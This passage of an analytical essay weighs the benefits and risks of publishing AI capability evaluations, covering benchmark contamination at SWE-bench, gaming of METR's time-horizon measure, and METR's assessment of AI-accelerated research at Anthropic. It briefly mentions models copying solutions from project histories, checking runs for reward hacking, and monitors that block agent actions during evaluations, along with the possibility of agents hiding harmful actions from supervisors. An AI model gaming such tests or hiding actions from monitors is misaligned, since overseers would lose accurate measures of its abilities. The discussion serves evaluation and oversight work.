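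ARC Evals believed that publishing more would have reduced risk overall, and said it was sympathetic to Christiano's arguments, though less confident. It held material back because some reviewers of the draft had significant concerns and there had been little public debate. It still planned to share some of the unpublished material with AI companies and policymakers. Not publishing that material would keep it from amateurs but not from the organisations best able to use it to build stronger models.

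The team also appointed outsiders to oversee its decisions. According to ARC Evals' *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee*, the committee could advise the team and criticise it publicly but had no legal power over it. The standard was that the team should impose risks on society only if those risks were small compared with the risks from AI developers and brought proportionate benefits. This standard is lenient because the risks from developers may be very large, and it becomes more lenient as those risks grow.

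METR has since become more open about its methods while keeping many of its tasks private. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure. Evaluators choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small development set, then run the model on a larger, separate test set. This separation keeps them from tuning the scaffold to the tasks that decide the score. It also limits how much they improve the agent, since most of the work goes into running about 1,000 attempts and checking them for reward hacking. METR publishes a time horizon once the model is public and METR is confident in its estimate. It has also released its analysis code and Hawk, its platform for running large-scale evaluations.

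Evaluation runs themselves have become more dangerous. In 2023, people supervised every run and approved each action on the web. ARC Evals judged that the agents were not capable enough to hide harmful actions from these supervisors, but said this might change as models improved. The Hugging Face attack began during a capability evaluation at OpenAI. In September 2026, METR's *Notes* described a monitor that checks each action an agent takes during evaluations and can block it. *Notes* also described the remaining gaps in the evidence that the monitor works.

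## Whether published evaluations become targets for developers

Evaluators who keep their elicitation methods private can still help developers by publishing a test with an automatic scorer, because anyone can run the test as often as they like.

### Selection, training and contamination

A developer can build several versions of a model or scaffold and select the one that scores best. It can also write or buy problems like those in the test and reward the model for solving them. Contamination can happen unintentionally, when the web pages the developer collects for training include the test's questions or answers.

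Suppose a model initially solves 40% of every kind of software task. These invented figures show roughly how each process might change its success rates.

| What the developer did | Published test | New tasks of the same kind | Other software work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Selected the best-scoring design | 50% | 47% | 46% |
| Trained on similar tasks | 60% | 57% | 44% |
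| Absorbed the answers | 60% | 40% | 40% |

Selection and training can both make a model better at real work, while contamination raises only its score. If the test measures hacking, training on similar tasks makes the model better at hacking, which is a hazard regardless of the score. Contamination makes the model look more dangerous than it is, which is an error on the cautious side at first. It becomes a problem when people who have learned to discount high scores see one that is accurate.

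Choosing the design with the best test score can also inflate the measurement. If a developer tries 20 equally good designs, each solving 40% of tasks on average, the top scorer will get about 53% on a test of 50 tasks, assuming the designs' errors are independent. On 500 tasks it would get about 44%. Training on similar tasks can also mislead evaluators who treat the score as a sign of general ability, because most of the improvement may be in one kind of task.

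### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and the code from before the bug was fixed. The project's own tests then check the model's repair. OpenAI wanted to use these ordinary programming tasks to track a danger under its Preparedness Framework, where the ability to do software engineering without human help was a key part of the "Medium" risk level for model autonomy.

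Many of the problems in SWE-bench were unfair, so OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of them, with three people checking each. It discarded a problem if any reviewer found a serious fault. This removed 68.3% of the problems reviewed. In August 2024 it published 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of these, compared with 16% of the original set. OpenAI warned at the time that models trained on internet text had probably already seen some of the material.

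Companies soon used the benchmark to promote their products as well. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic put the score next to their other headline figures when they launched models, and how vendors put it in sales presentations. The best score reached 80.9%. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same.

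OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. One is that many tests were still faulty. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. Some tests required a particular function name that the instructions never mentioned, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for. A model that knew only what the instructions said would therefore have struggled to score much above 84%.

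The other reason is contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem statement. In one case, Google's model needed only the problem's ID number to recall which lines of code the repair had changed. Because GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks.

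GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the instructions left out. In its written reasoning, the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced that parameter. The 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months. Earlier models may have solved some of the same problems, so contamination doesn't necessarily explain the whole rise. Faulty tests also lowered scores while contamination raised them, and nobody could say how large either effect was.

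OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a set of longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation, which Ganhotra notes had lasted five months. Some of the broken tasks favour the model because their tests accept incomplete repairs. But a separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of all the tasks could not be solved from the information given. A model without inside knowledge would then score at most 76% to 85%, so 80.3% is suspiciously close to the limit or above it. Copying is one likely cause. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the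 test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

### Did the benchmark speed anything up?

The rise in SWE-bench Verified scores from 33.2% to 80.9% in about 18 months doesn't show that the benchmark sped up models' progress at programming, although it fits what critics of published evaluations fear. Companies already wanted coding agents because customers pay for them, and the original SWE-bench was already public. If OpenAI had never made the Verified version, developers would probably have used another test to choose their designs.

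Scores seem to influence what developers work on. OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can affect research priorities, which could happen only if researchers pay attention to the results. By removing so many unfair problems, OpenAI may even have made scores more useful for choosing between designs. Nobody has measured how much scores influence developers' work. That would require comparing progress on skills that have a prominent public test with progress on equally profitable skills that don't.

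The closest thing to such a comparison is Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, which found faster progress on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics. Developers explicitly target both fields, and computers can easily check answers in them. The speed-up might therefore come from developers targeting the tests, from customer demand or from the ease of checking answers, and the data don't separate these causes.

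The evidence is clearer that people regard test tasks as training material. ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, asks an agent to rebuild a program that it can run but not read. The company Vetto then made 50 tasks of the same kind. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* recommends such tasks for reinforcement learning as well as for testing, because each one has many automatic checks, which give a model frequent feedback. Vetto has a product to promote, but its technical point is sound, since a scorer that can grade a model's work in a test can also grade it during training.

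There is much stronger evidence that publishing evaluations makes them less useful as measurements than that it accelerates capability development. OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified to track a risk, but 18 months later it could no longer use the benchmark on its best models.

### How to game a time horizon

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known measure of how well AI agents can work alone. METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, though for some tasks it has only an estimate. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve of the form

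probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β* × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))),

where *t* is the time a human needs, *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is exactly one half. A model with a horizon of four hours and a *β* of 0.7 would succeed on about 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work and not how long the model runs, since agents usually finish much faster than people.

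The December 2025 forum post *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's time-horizon estimates relied on few tasks. During 2025 the leading models' horizons rose from about one hour to about four, and METR had only 14 tasks in that range. METR had also published descriptions of its tasks, many of which were hacking contests or machine learning problems. A developer could have written similar problems, or paid a data company to write them, and trained on them.

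The post doesn't claim that developers trained on those skills to improve their place on METR's graph. They had other reasons to do so, and OpenAI had openly targeted both skills for its coding models. The post suggests that Anthropic's caution about hacking may have lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's place on the graph. The model solved around 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but none of the six lasting two to four hours, most of which were hacking contests. Its estimated horizon was 59 minutes.

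Training a model on hacking contests to raise its time horizon would cause both kinds of harm. The model would really be better at hacking, and anyone who read the time horizon as a measure of general autonomy would think the model had improved at everything else too.

The post also made a weaker criticism, that METR's choice of curve might be producing the steady exponential trend. A METR employee, speaking personally, replied that other curves give the same trend, because the task lengths are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' raw scores have risen at a roughly constant rate. A later analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons of individual models were much less certain, since a systematic error in the human times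 could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

None of these checks can rule out targeted training, because it would raise scores on the same tasks whichever curve evaluators fitted. Changing the tasks is more informative. When METR (2026) revised its task set, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. These changes don't look like evidence of gaming, since a model trained for the old tasks should have done worse on a new set. They also show how much the estimates depend on which tasks evaluators choose.

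The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people two minutes are about as hard for AI systems as tasks taking 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

In a January 2026 METR note on what time horizons can and cannot show, one of the original paper's main authors wrote that anything a computer can grade can become a training environment. Developers train their models heavily in such environments, so computer-graded tests will tend to overstate real-world performance unless evaluators make them more realistic than the developers' own environments, which is hard. Success would create another problem, because the evaluators would then have a better training environment than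 the developers had, and publishing it would help those developers more than publishing a bad test would.

One way to keep evaluations from becoming targets is to use tasks that people have to judge. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) included some in their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Meanwhile, the models' coding ability had continued to grow exponentially.

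This pattern could arise because developers mostly improve what they can grade automatically, or simply because judgement is harder to learn. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports a similar gap in ordinary work. At 80% reliability, horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred the benchmark figures from a general capability index, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but only an enormous conversion error would close the gap.

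### Steiner's question

Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, asked on LessWrong why anyone considers capability benchmarks to be safety work. Steiner had little use for knowing how good models were at machine learning, but someone building an AI to do machine learning research would benefit from a test that showed where the AI could improve.

Some people replied that governments need measurable thresholds before they can restrict anything. Others argued that one more public test won't noticeably speed up developers, who already have plenty of internal benchmarks. They said it would mainly let everyone else see progress that developers can already see.

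Developers do have their own tests. Ganhotra notes that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on a benchmark called "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for the previous model, and disclosed nothing about what was in it. Anthropic and the coding company Cursor have also announced scores on their own tests. But a developer can have many benchmarks and still not have enough good ones. After each of its two audits, OpenAI asked outside researchers to help build better coding tests, so it probably didn't have all it needed. The reply is convincing for another set of routine bug fixes, but less so for a realistic test of research ability that took specialists a year to write.

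#### Tests of AI research

The worry that developers will treat evaluations as targets is greatest for tests of whether models can automate AI research, because developers want this dangerous capability. A company that raises its score by making its model better at research can use that model to help build the next one, which speeds up AI development, the harm the evaluators were trying to anticipate. Commercial pressure pushes the score up even if nobody in the company cares about the published figure.

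Evaluators still have reason to test for research ability, even if developers treat published evaluations as targets. A developer with strong reasons to build this capability will probably do so with or without the evaluation, and outsiders will then need a warning more. Evaluators can warn them by publishing the scores while keeping the tasks private.

#### Tests of weapons knowledge

Steiner was not worried about bioweapons tests, because a company's profit motive there mostly aligns with the public interest. Few customers will pay for a model that is better at helping amateurs make a virus, and a company whose model did so would face a scandal. Companies are more likely to use the test to find and remove the ability, as researchers did with WMDP.

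Developers who want a respectable product have little commercial reason to train their models to do well on weapons tests, which is a good argument for treating these tests differently from other evaluations. But someone who wants a weapon could train an open model on a published test. The dangerous skill may also be close to a profitable one. In biology, for example, drug companies would pay for a model that is good at planning experiments. Hacking is closer still, because companies sell the same ability to people who defend computer systems. The commercial case for publishing weapons tests is therefore strongest when the tasks have no legitimate use, but evaluators are most reluctant to publish those tasks for security reasons.

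### Remedies and what they cost

Evaluators can guard against this by keeping their tasks private. METR requires companies that host open models for its evaluations to retain none of the data, because a test is no longer private once a company has stored the questions. This protects the answers, but it does little to stop developers from training on similar tasks if the evaluators have described what the test covers. If evaluators hid the subject too, developers would find it hard to know what danger they are supposed to avoid.

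Private tests are also expensive and hard to check. OpenAI says it will invest more in privately written benchmarks such as GDPval, in which experts write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the answers, but it acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources. Outsiders discovered the many faults in SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks only because they could read them. A private test with equally bad tasks might stay in use for years.

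Ganhotra proposes that every published leaderboard come with an audit trail that includes the results of manual review, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaks, and a separate score on the cleanest tasks. A private test could meet much of this standard if its owners let independent reviewers see the questions. OpenAI did not meet it even for the two public benchmarks it abandoned, because it published its overall findings without its verdict on each task.

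An easier measure is to put a canary string in the test files, a unique marker that developers can search for when they filter their training data. OpenAI recommends strict use of these markers, along with password protection. They work only if developers cooperate, and they are lost when someone copies a question without the marker. They would not have protected SWE-bench Verified, because its bug reports and fixes were on public websites before the test was created. They also do not prevent selection, since a developer can run a test repeatedly without training on it.

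Evaluators can also delay publishing tasks until they are no longer at the frontier. A developer then learns less about where its newest model is weak, and outsiders can eventually check the work. But that check may come too late to affect decisions about releasing the models tested. METR's revised estimate of the doubling time for time horizons since 2024 was 89 days, which implies about 17-fold growth during a one-year delay.

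Pooling many tests into one score makes it harder for developers to gain much by inflating their result on any one test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a statistical method for putting models on a single scale even when they have taken different tests. In a simple average of 20 benchmarks, inflating one score by 10 points would raise the average by only half a point. Pooling gives less protection if half the benchmarks are programming tests and developers train for programming in general. A pooled score is also a poor basis for a decision about a specific danger, because a model could cross the threshold for helping with a biological weapon while its overall score hardly moved.

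Developers sometimes want secrecy for the same reason evaluators do. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could accelerate other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and say which ones depended on redacted material. Readers still have to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR says often had several plausible interpretations.

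## Whether publishing results informs the public more than it speeds development

Published results can speed up AI development even if no developer trains on the test. News that AI is improving quickly may persuade legislators to regulate it, but it may also persuade investors to fund it. Evaluators who want to reduce risk therefore need some idea of which reaction is stronger.

### Christiano's estimate

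In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano argued that publishing does far more good than harm. His first reason was that underestimating AI can do damage. A company decides how well to guard a model partly by what a thief could do with it, so if it underestimates the model, it will guard it badly. Even a cautious developer may wrongly assume that its model can't distinguish a test from the real world. He thought realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent, though he said this was hard to quantify.

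He also argued that outsiders learn more from published results than insiders do. People who work with language models already have a strong sense of what the models can do, and written accounts have the least effect on the people pushing hardest for faster progress.

Investors are outsiders too, so the argument also needs policy to respond to clear evidence more than investment does. In 2023 many people were already building bigger models as fast as they could. Christiano thought each extra enthusiast added less because chips, investment and trained scientists were limited, whereas the policies of governments and companies depended more on clarity and consensus. This reasoning applies better to enthusiasm than to money, because investment was itself one of the limits. For money, Christiano relied on the overhang argument that investing earlier leaves less room for growth later.

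He was also sceptical of large claims about acceleration. Progress depends on hardware, talent, funding, customers and ideas, so few single influences can have a very large effect. The same reasoning should make us doubt that published results could cut risk by tens of percent, since policy also has many causes. Christiano recognised that such a large reduction is hard to achieve, but thought that understanding capabilities was an exception.

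Christiano's overall estimate, which he called "a wild guess", was that sharing information does 5 to 10 times as much good as the resulting acceleration does harm. If sharing cut the risk by 20%, acceleration would offset 2 to 4 percentage points of that reduction. The estimate leaves some room for error, but if the benefits are a third of what he guessed and the harm is twice as large, the ratio falls to between 0.8 and 1.7, and publishing might do more harm than good.

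### Cotra's survey

Christiano believed that most AI safety researchers agreed with him, and wrote that he would become more sceptical if a majority turned out to be opposed. Ajeya Cotra asked some of them a similar question in September 2023. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy and wanted to fund better measurements of what language models can do in the real world. The survey was meant to guard against the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic member of a group goes ahead with something that most of the others rightly think is harmful.

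Cotra wrote to 47 people and 30 replied. Leaving aside whether the money could do more good elsewhere, 11 thought the grants would be positive and 14 leaned that way. Four had no idea, and one leaned negative. Their first instincts were less favourable. Sixteen liked the idea and 11 felt torn.

The 47 were relatively senior people who had worked full-time on existential risk from AI for several years. Cotra tried to include academics, company staff, policy specialists and people close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and chose people likely to have their own views. But Cotra's invitation said the work would probably bring superhuman AI sooner and the benefits outweighed this, so respondents knew which answer the funder favoured. Some respondents also had a stake in evaluations, including Christiano, who then ran METR's parent organisation. Cotra disclosed being married to him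 and made METR ineligible for the grants for that reason.

Despite the low response rate, the survey is good evidence that most of the people Cotra chose for it would not have stopped the grants. Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been against the grants, the 25 in favour would still have been 53% of the whole group. The survey is much weaker evidence that the majority was right, because respondents were predicting how investors and governments would react, and Cotra had chosen them for their experience of AI risk.

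The survey also asked about measuring capabilities in general. Jonathan Uesato, a respondent, was even more confident that dangerous capability evaluations do good, because they focus more on safety, are easier to interpret and have less to do with advancing overall capabilities. That seems right for a test of whether a model helps amateurs make a virus, since a high score would attract few investors, but wrong for a test of whether AI can automate AI research, which is also the capability developers most want. Other respondents were more doubtful. Oliver Habryka, who leaned positive, thought that small projects were probably fine but that paying for a $5 million training run on games would be bad. Nate Soares, who had no overall view, doubted that anyone had a workable plan for acting on the results.

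### Who uses the time-horizon graph

In March 2025, METR first published its time-horizon graph, which shows the length of the tasks that each new model completes half the time. The graph is a good test of Christiano's premises because so many people have seen it. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the graph many people's first introduction to the idea that AI will matter a great deal.

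Published results also inform specialists. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, more than double the figure for a model released two and a half months earlier. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who had since joined METR, called the forecast much too conservative, although METR's confidence interval for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

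Investors have also used the graph. In its essay *2026*, written for company founders, the venture capital firm Sequoia called the performance of long-running agents the "one exponential curve to bet on" and credited METR with tracking it. Sequoia extrapolated the trend to agents that do a day of expert work by 2028, a year by 2034 and a century by 2037. METR had measured the trend mainly on software tasks, but Sequoia applied it to agents in general and advised founders to plan accordingly.

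#### The charge that it serves investors

Sequoia's essay gave one critic, who had written a task for METR's test suite, a reason to be less proud of that work. The critic argued in 2026 that the graph was more useful to AI companies, their investors and their suppliers than to the public. In the critic's view, the graph had probably brought more money into AI, because investors tend to follow one another. The critic also thought that anyone interested enough to study it was probably using AI already and knew roughly what it could do, even if their impression was six months out of date. The best-known articles citing the graph, the critic judged, emphasized safety no more than other writing about AI did. An article in *The New York Times* reported that both optimists and people worried about AI used the graph, and one in *The Atlantic* used it to discuss whether AI was a financial bubble.

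The critic compared the graph to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chip companies came to treat this as a schedule because each expected to fall behind if it moved more slowly. A graph of AI progress could likewise cause some of the progress it predicts, even if no company trains on METR's tasks. A commenter objected that the models up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out before the graph did. This is a good reply for the original six-year trend, but it doesn't apply to models released since the graph was published.

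A METR staff member, speaking personally, answered a similar worry by arguing that AI companies already believed in recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, and openly aimed for it. The public did not believe in it, the staff member said, so METR was telling the public what the companies already thought. If METR's graph had mainly attracted investment in self-improvement, the staff member expected that companies would be asking METR how to make better agents, customers would be choosing products by time horizon, and companies' plans would include target horizons. Someone speaking as an employee of a large developer added that ordinary customers neither know nor care about benchmark results, and that the graph had nothing to do with the company's interest in automating research.

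These are sensible ways to check whether developers and their customers are following the graph, but they would reveal little about investors, since a venture capitalist has no reason to ask METR how to build an agent. Sequoia's essay is better evidence about investors because it shows one prominent firm treating the graph as a reason to build companies. But the essay doesn't show that Sequoia would have invested less without the graph. The firm thanked people from OpenAI and Anthropic for reviewing drafts, so it had other ways to learn how quickly agents were improving.

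#### Whether more money would matter

The largest developers did not seem to be waiting for encouragement either. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a commentary on the company's application to sell shares to the public, Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement. Anthropic had raised $141 billion, had $131 billion on hand, and had committed about $800 billion to buying computing power.

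If METR's graph were responsible for a thousandth of the money Anthropic raised, that would be $141 million, about three and a half times what Open Philanthropy offered in its call for technical safety research. So even a tiny effect on investors could be large compared with the money available for safety. But another $141 million would probably not have helped a company with that much cash improve its models noticeably faster. The graph may matter more for small companies that need to convince investors that agents will soon work.

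#### Whether the graph informs people accurately

Witkin objects instead that the graph misinforms people. Its scale depends on how long human engineers took to do the tasks. METR recruited these engineers mainly through its staff's professional contacts and paid them by the hour, with bonuses for speed. It had only about three successful attempts per task. On problems from METR's own software, the people who maintained the code were 5 to 18 times as fast as the recruited engineers.

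Suppose that all the human times are too long by one of these factors. At a doubling time of seven months, a forecast based on the graph would be too early by

7 × log₂(5) ≈ 16 months, or 7 × log₂(18) ≈ 29 months.

That could ruin an investor who needs a product to work next year, but it would matter less to a legislator deciding whether to prepare at all. Witkin replies that the errors are probably not the same for every task. If the times for long tasks are the most exaggerated, real progress is also slower than the graph suggests. This criticism is reasonable, but Witkin goes too far in concluding that nobody can learn anything meaningful from the graph. ErnestScribbler's later analysis allowed for uncertainty in the human times and got nearly the same doubling time.

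If the graph does exaggerate, it exaggerates both the danger and the business opportunity, so its errors don't show which audience it influences more. METR's other results do not always encourage investors. In one study, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. Journalists apparently found that study at least as interesting as the graph, since ten of the 23 press items listed on METR's home page date from July 10 to 21, 2025, just after METR published it.

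### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026, is a harder case because much of the evidence came from inside the company. METR tried to find out how much AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research, rather than setting a model test tasks. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on it, examining internal data and conducting about 15 interviews.

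METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true rate was 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, this score had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

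The estimate depended on how METR did the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR said the 1.4 figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models were less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, so if progress has doubled in speed, it would be running at about 1.2 times the old rate without the extra help from AI.

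Anthropic redacted most of the strongest evidence from the published version of METR's assessment to avoid accelerating other developers. Cotra, who didn't work on the assessment, notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration were redacted. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks that might limit further acceleration.

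#### What outsiders learned

Even with these gaps, METR gave the public information that Anthropic had not. In August, Anthropic's public risk report described a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2 and the company said the speed-up might plausibly have exceeded that. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

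Cotra used METR's headline figure to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Models improve through more training computation as well as better methods, so if AI has doubled the overall rate by improving the methods alone, the methods must be improving more than twice as fast. Cotra allowed for a factor of 2 to 3. In a simple model where researchers' work and computation for experiments matter equally, and the computation is held fixed,

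speed-up in methods = √(speed-up in researchers' work).

The researchers would then have to work 4 to 9 times as fast. Cotra raised this to about 10 because good ideas get harder to find over time. Anthropic staff had informally reported a speed-up of about 12-fold. The estimate is rough, but it shows how much outsiders can infer from one published number.

Cotra called METR's report the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years. Mowshowitz changed his mind much less, because companies had already been warning about acceleration and six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x. He was surprised that so many others, including people at METR, had not expected substantial acceleration. This supports Christiano's claim that published results mainly inform people outside the companies, and those people can include professional evaluators.

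#### How legislators and the press responded

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) carried an Associated Press report on the day the finding was published, under a headline linking it to the debate about slowing AI down. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) also mentioned the redactions in its headline. At least some of the coverage therefore presented the result as a matter of public concern and reported that much of the evidence was missing.

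Legislators took an interest within weeks. On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic asking for an unredacted copy of the report. Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne replied the same day, in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026), asking for a confidential copy by December 11. In the United States, Mowshowitz endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

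This is some of the clearest evidence that published results can influence legislators, although the committee has so far only asked for more information. The evidence about investors is less clear. Before METR's report came out, Anthropic had told prospective shareholders that it might soon meet its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A shareholder could read that as a warning about the company or as a sign that its business plan was working.

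#### What the redactions mean for the argument

The redactions support part of the case against publishing, because Anthropic had seen all the evidence and said some of it could help other companies move faster. But Anthropic would want to hide useful information from competitors even if publishing it posed no danger to the public, and White called the material highly commercially sensitive. Byrne thought this reasoning reinforced the concern that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. The redactions therefore give good reason to think competitors would want the details, but they are weak evidence of how much those details would speed up AI progress overall.

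Christiano's first premise also has a gap. It divides people into insiders, who already know what AI can do, and outsiders, who don't. Researchers at a rival company know a great deal about AI but may know little about how Anthropic speeds up its own research. They would learn little from a time horizon for a public model, because they can test the model themselves, but they might learn a lot from Anthropic's internal experiments. The premise therefore holds up much better for scores on public models than for a company's private methods.

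Christiano wanted evaluators to share some details of how agents work as well as the agents' scores, because the two can be hard to separate. METR was able to publish its main conclusion without most of the sensitive evidence, so the public could learn that AI research was speeding up without rivals learning how. The conclusion could still encourage rivals to automate more of their own research, though Mowshowitz considered it consistent with what OpenAI and Anthropic had already been saying.

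But a conclusion published without its evidence is less persuasive. Someone who already doubts METR's judgement has little reason to accept an estimate whose best support is secret, and clear evidence was supposed to move policy. Byrne's request for a confidential copy is a reasonable compromise for this kind of result. A committee could examine the evidence without giving it to competitors, although the public would then have to trust the committee as well as METR.

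## Whether safety decisions need these evaluations

Evaluators can justify some risk of speeding up AI if companies and governments need their results to make good safety decisions. Barnes, in *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, says it would be good if someone had the job of looking at models and deciding whether they are going to kill us. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

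1. Strong precautions are expensive, so people will take them only when a model is dangerous enough.
2. Someone therefore has to measure how dangerous the model is.
3. Dangerous capability evaluations measure this well enough.
4. Someone acts on the result.

People disagree mostly about whether safety decisions have to wait for a measurement, whether the tests are good enough, and whether anyone will act on the results. Hardly anyone disputes that the strongest precautions, such as stopping work on better models, have serious drawbacks.

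### How conditional commitments work

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated precaution if a model reaches a capability threshold. Under the basic rule given in the talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, a developer without the necessary safeguards halts further capabilities work until it has them. The talk credits METR with first formulating the idea in early 2023, with advice from Christiano and others. According to Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, such promises appeal to people who disagree about the future of AI because someone who doubts that AI will ever help an amateur make a weapon can still accept strict rules for a model that does.

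Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, written in September 2023, matched levels of capability to "AI Safety Levels", sets of safeguards against misuse and against theft of a model's weights. Anthropic (2026) recalls that it described the lower levels in detail and left the higher ones mostly undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months.

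The thresholds are usually descriptions rather than scores. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Another is the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Evaluators have to decide which test results would show that a model fits such a description.

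Some laws now refer to these frameworks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma", in which legislating early may entrench bad policies and waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. California therefore lets companies design their own precautions but makes them disclose evidence that the state can check. New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws. Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give regulators a framework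 that meets certain criteria.

### Deciding without evaluations

A regulator could limit computing power instead, since it can count the operations in a training run before anyone tests the model. But a fixed limit goes out of date as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a developer could reach that ability with an eighth as much after three years. Barnett and Thiergart add that improvements made after training can produce dangerous capabilities without more training computation, as when a new scaffold made GPT-4 Turbo better at hacking. Regulators would also need evidence for where to set the limit, and the best evidence is what models of different sizes can do. Computing power seems more useful for deciding which models to test than for deciding which are safe.

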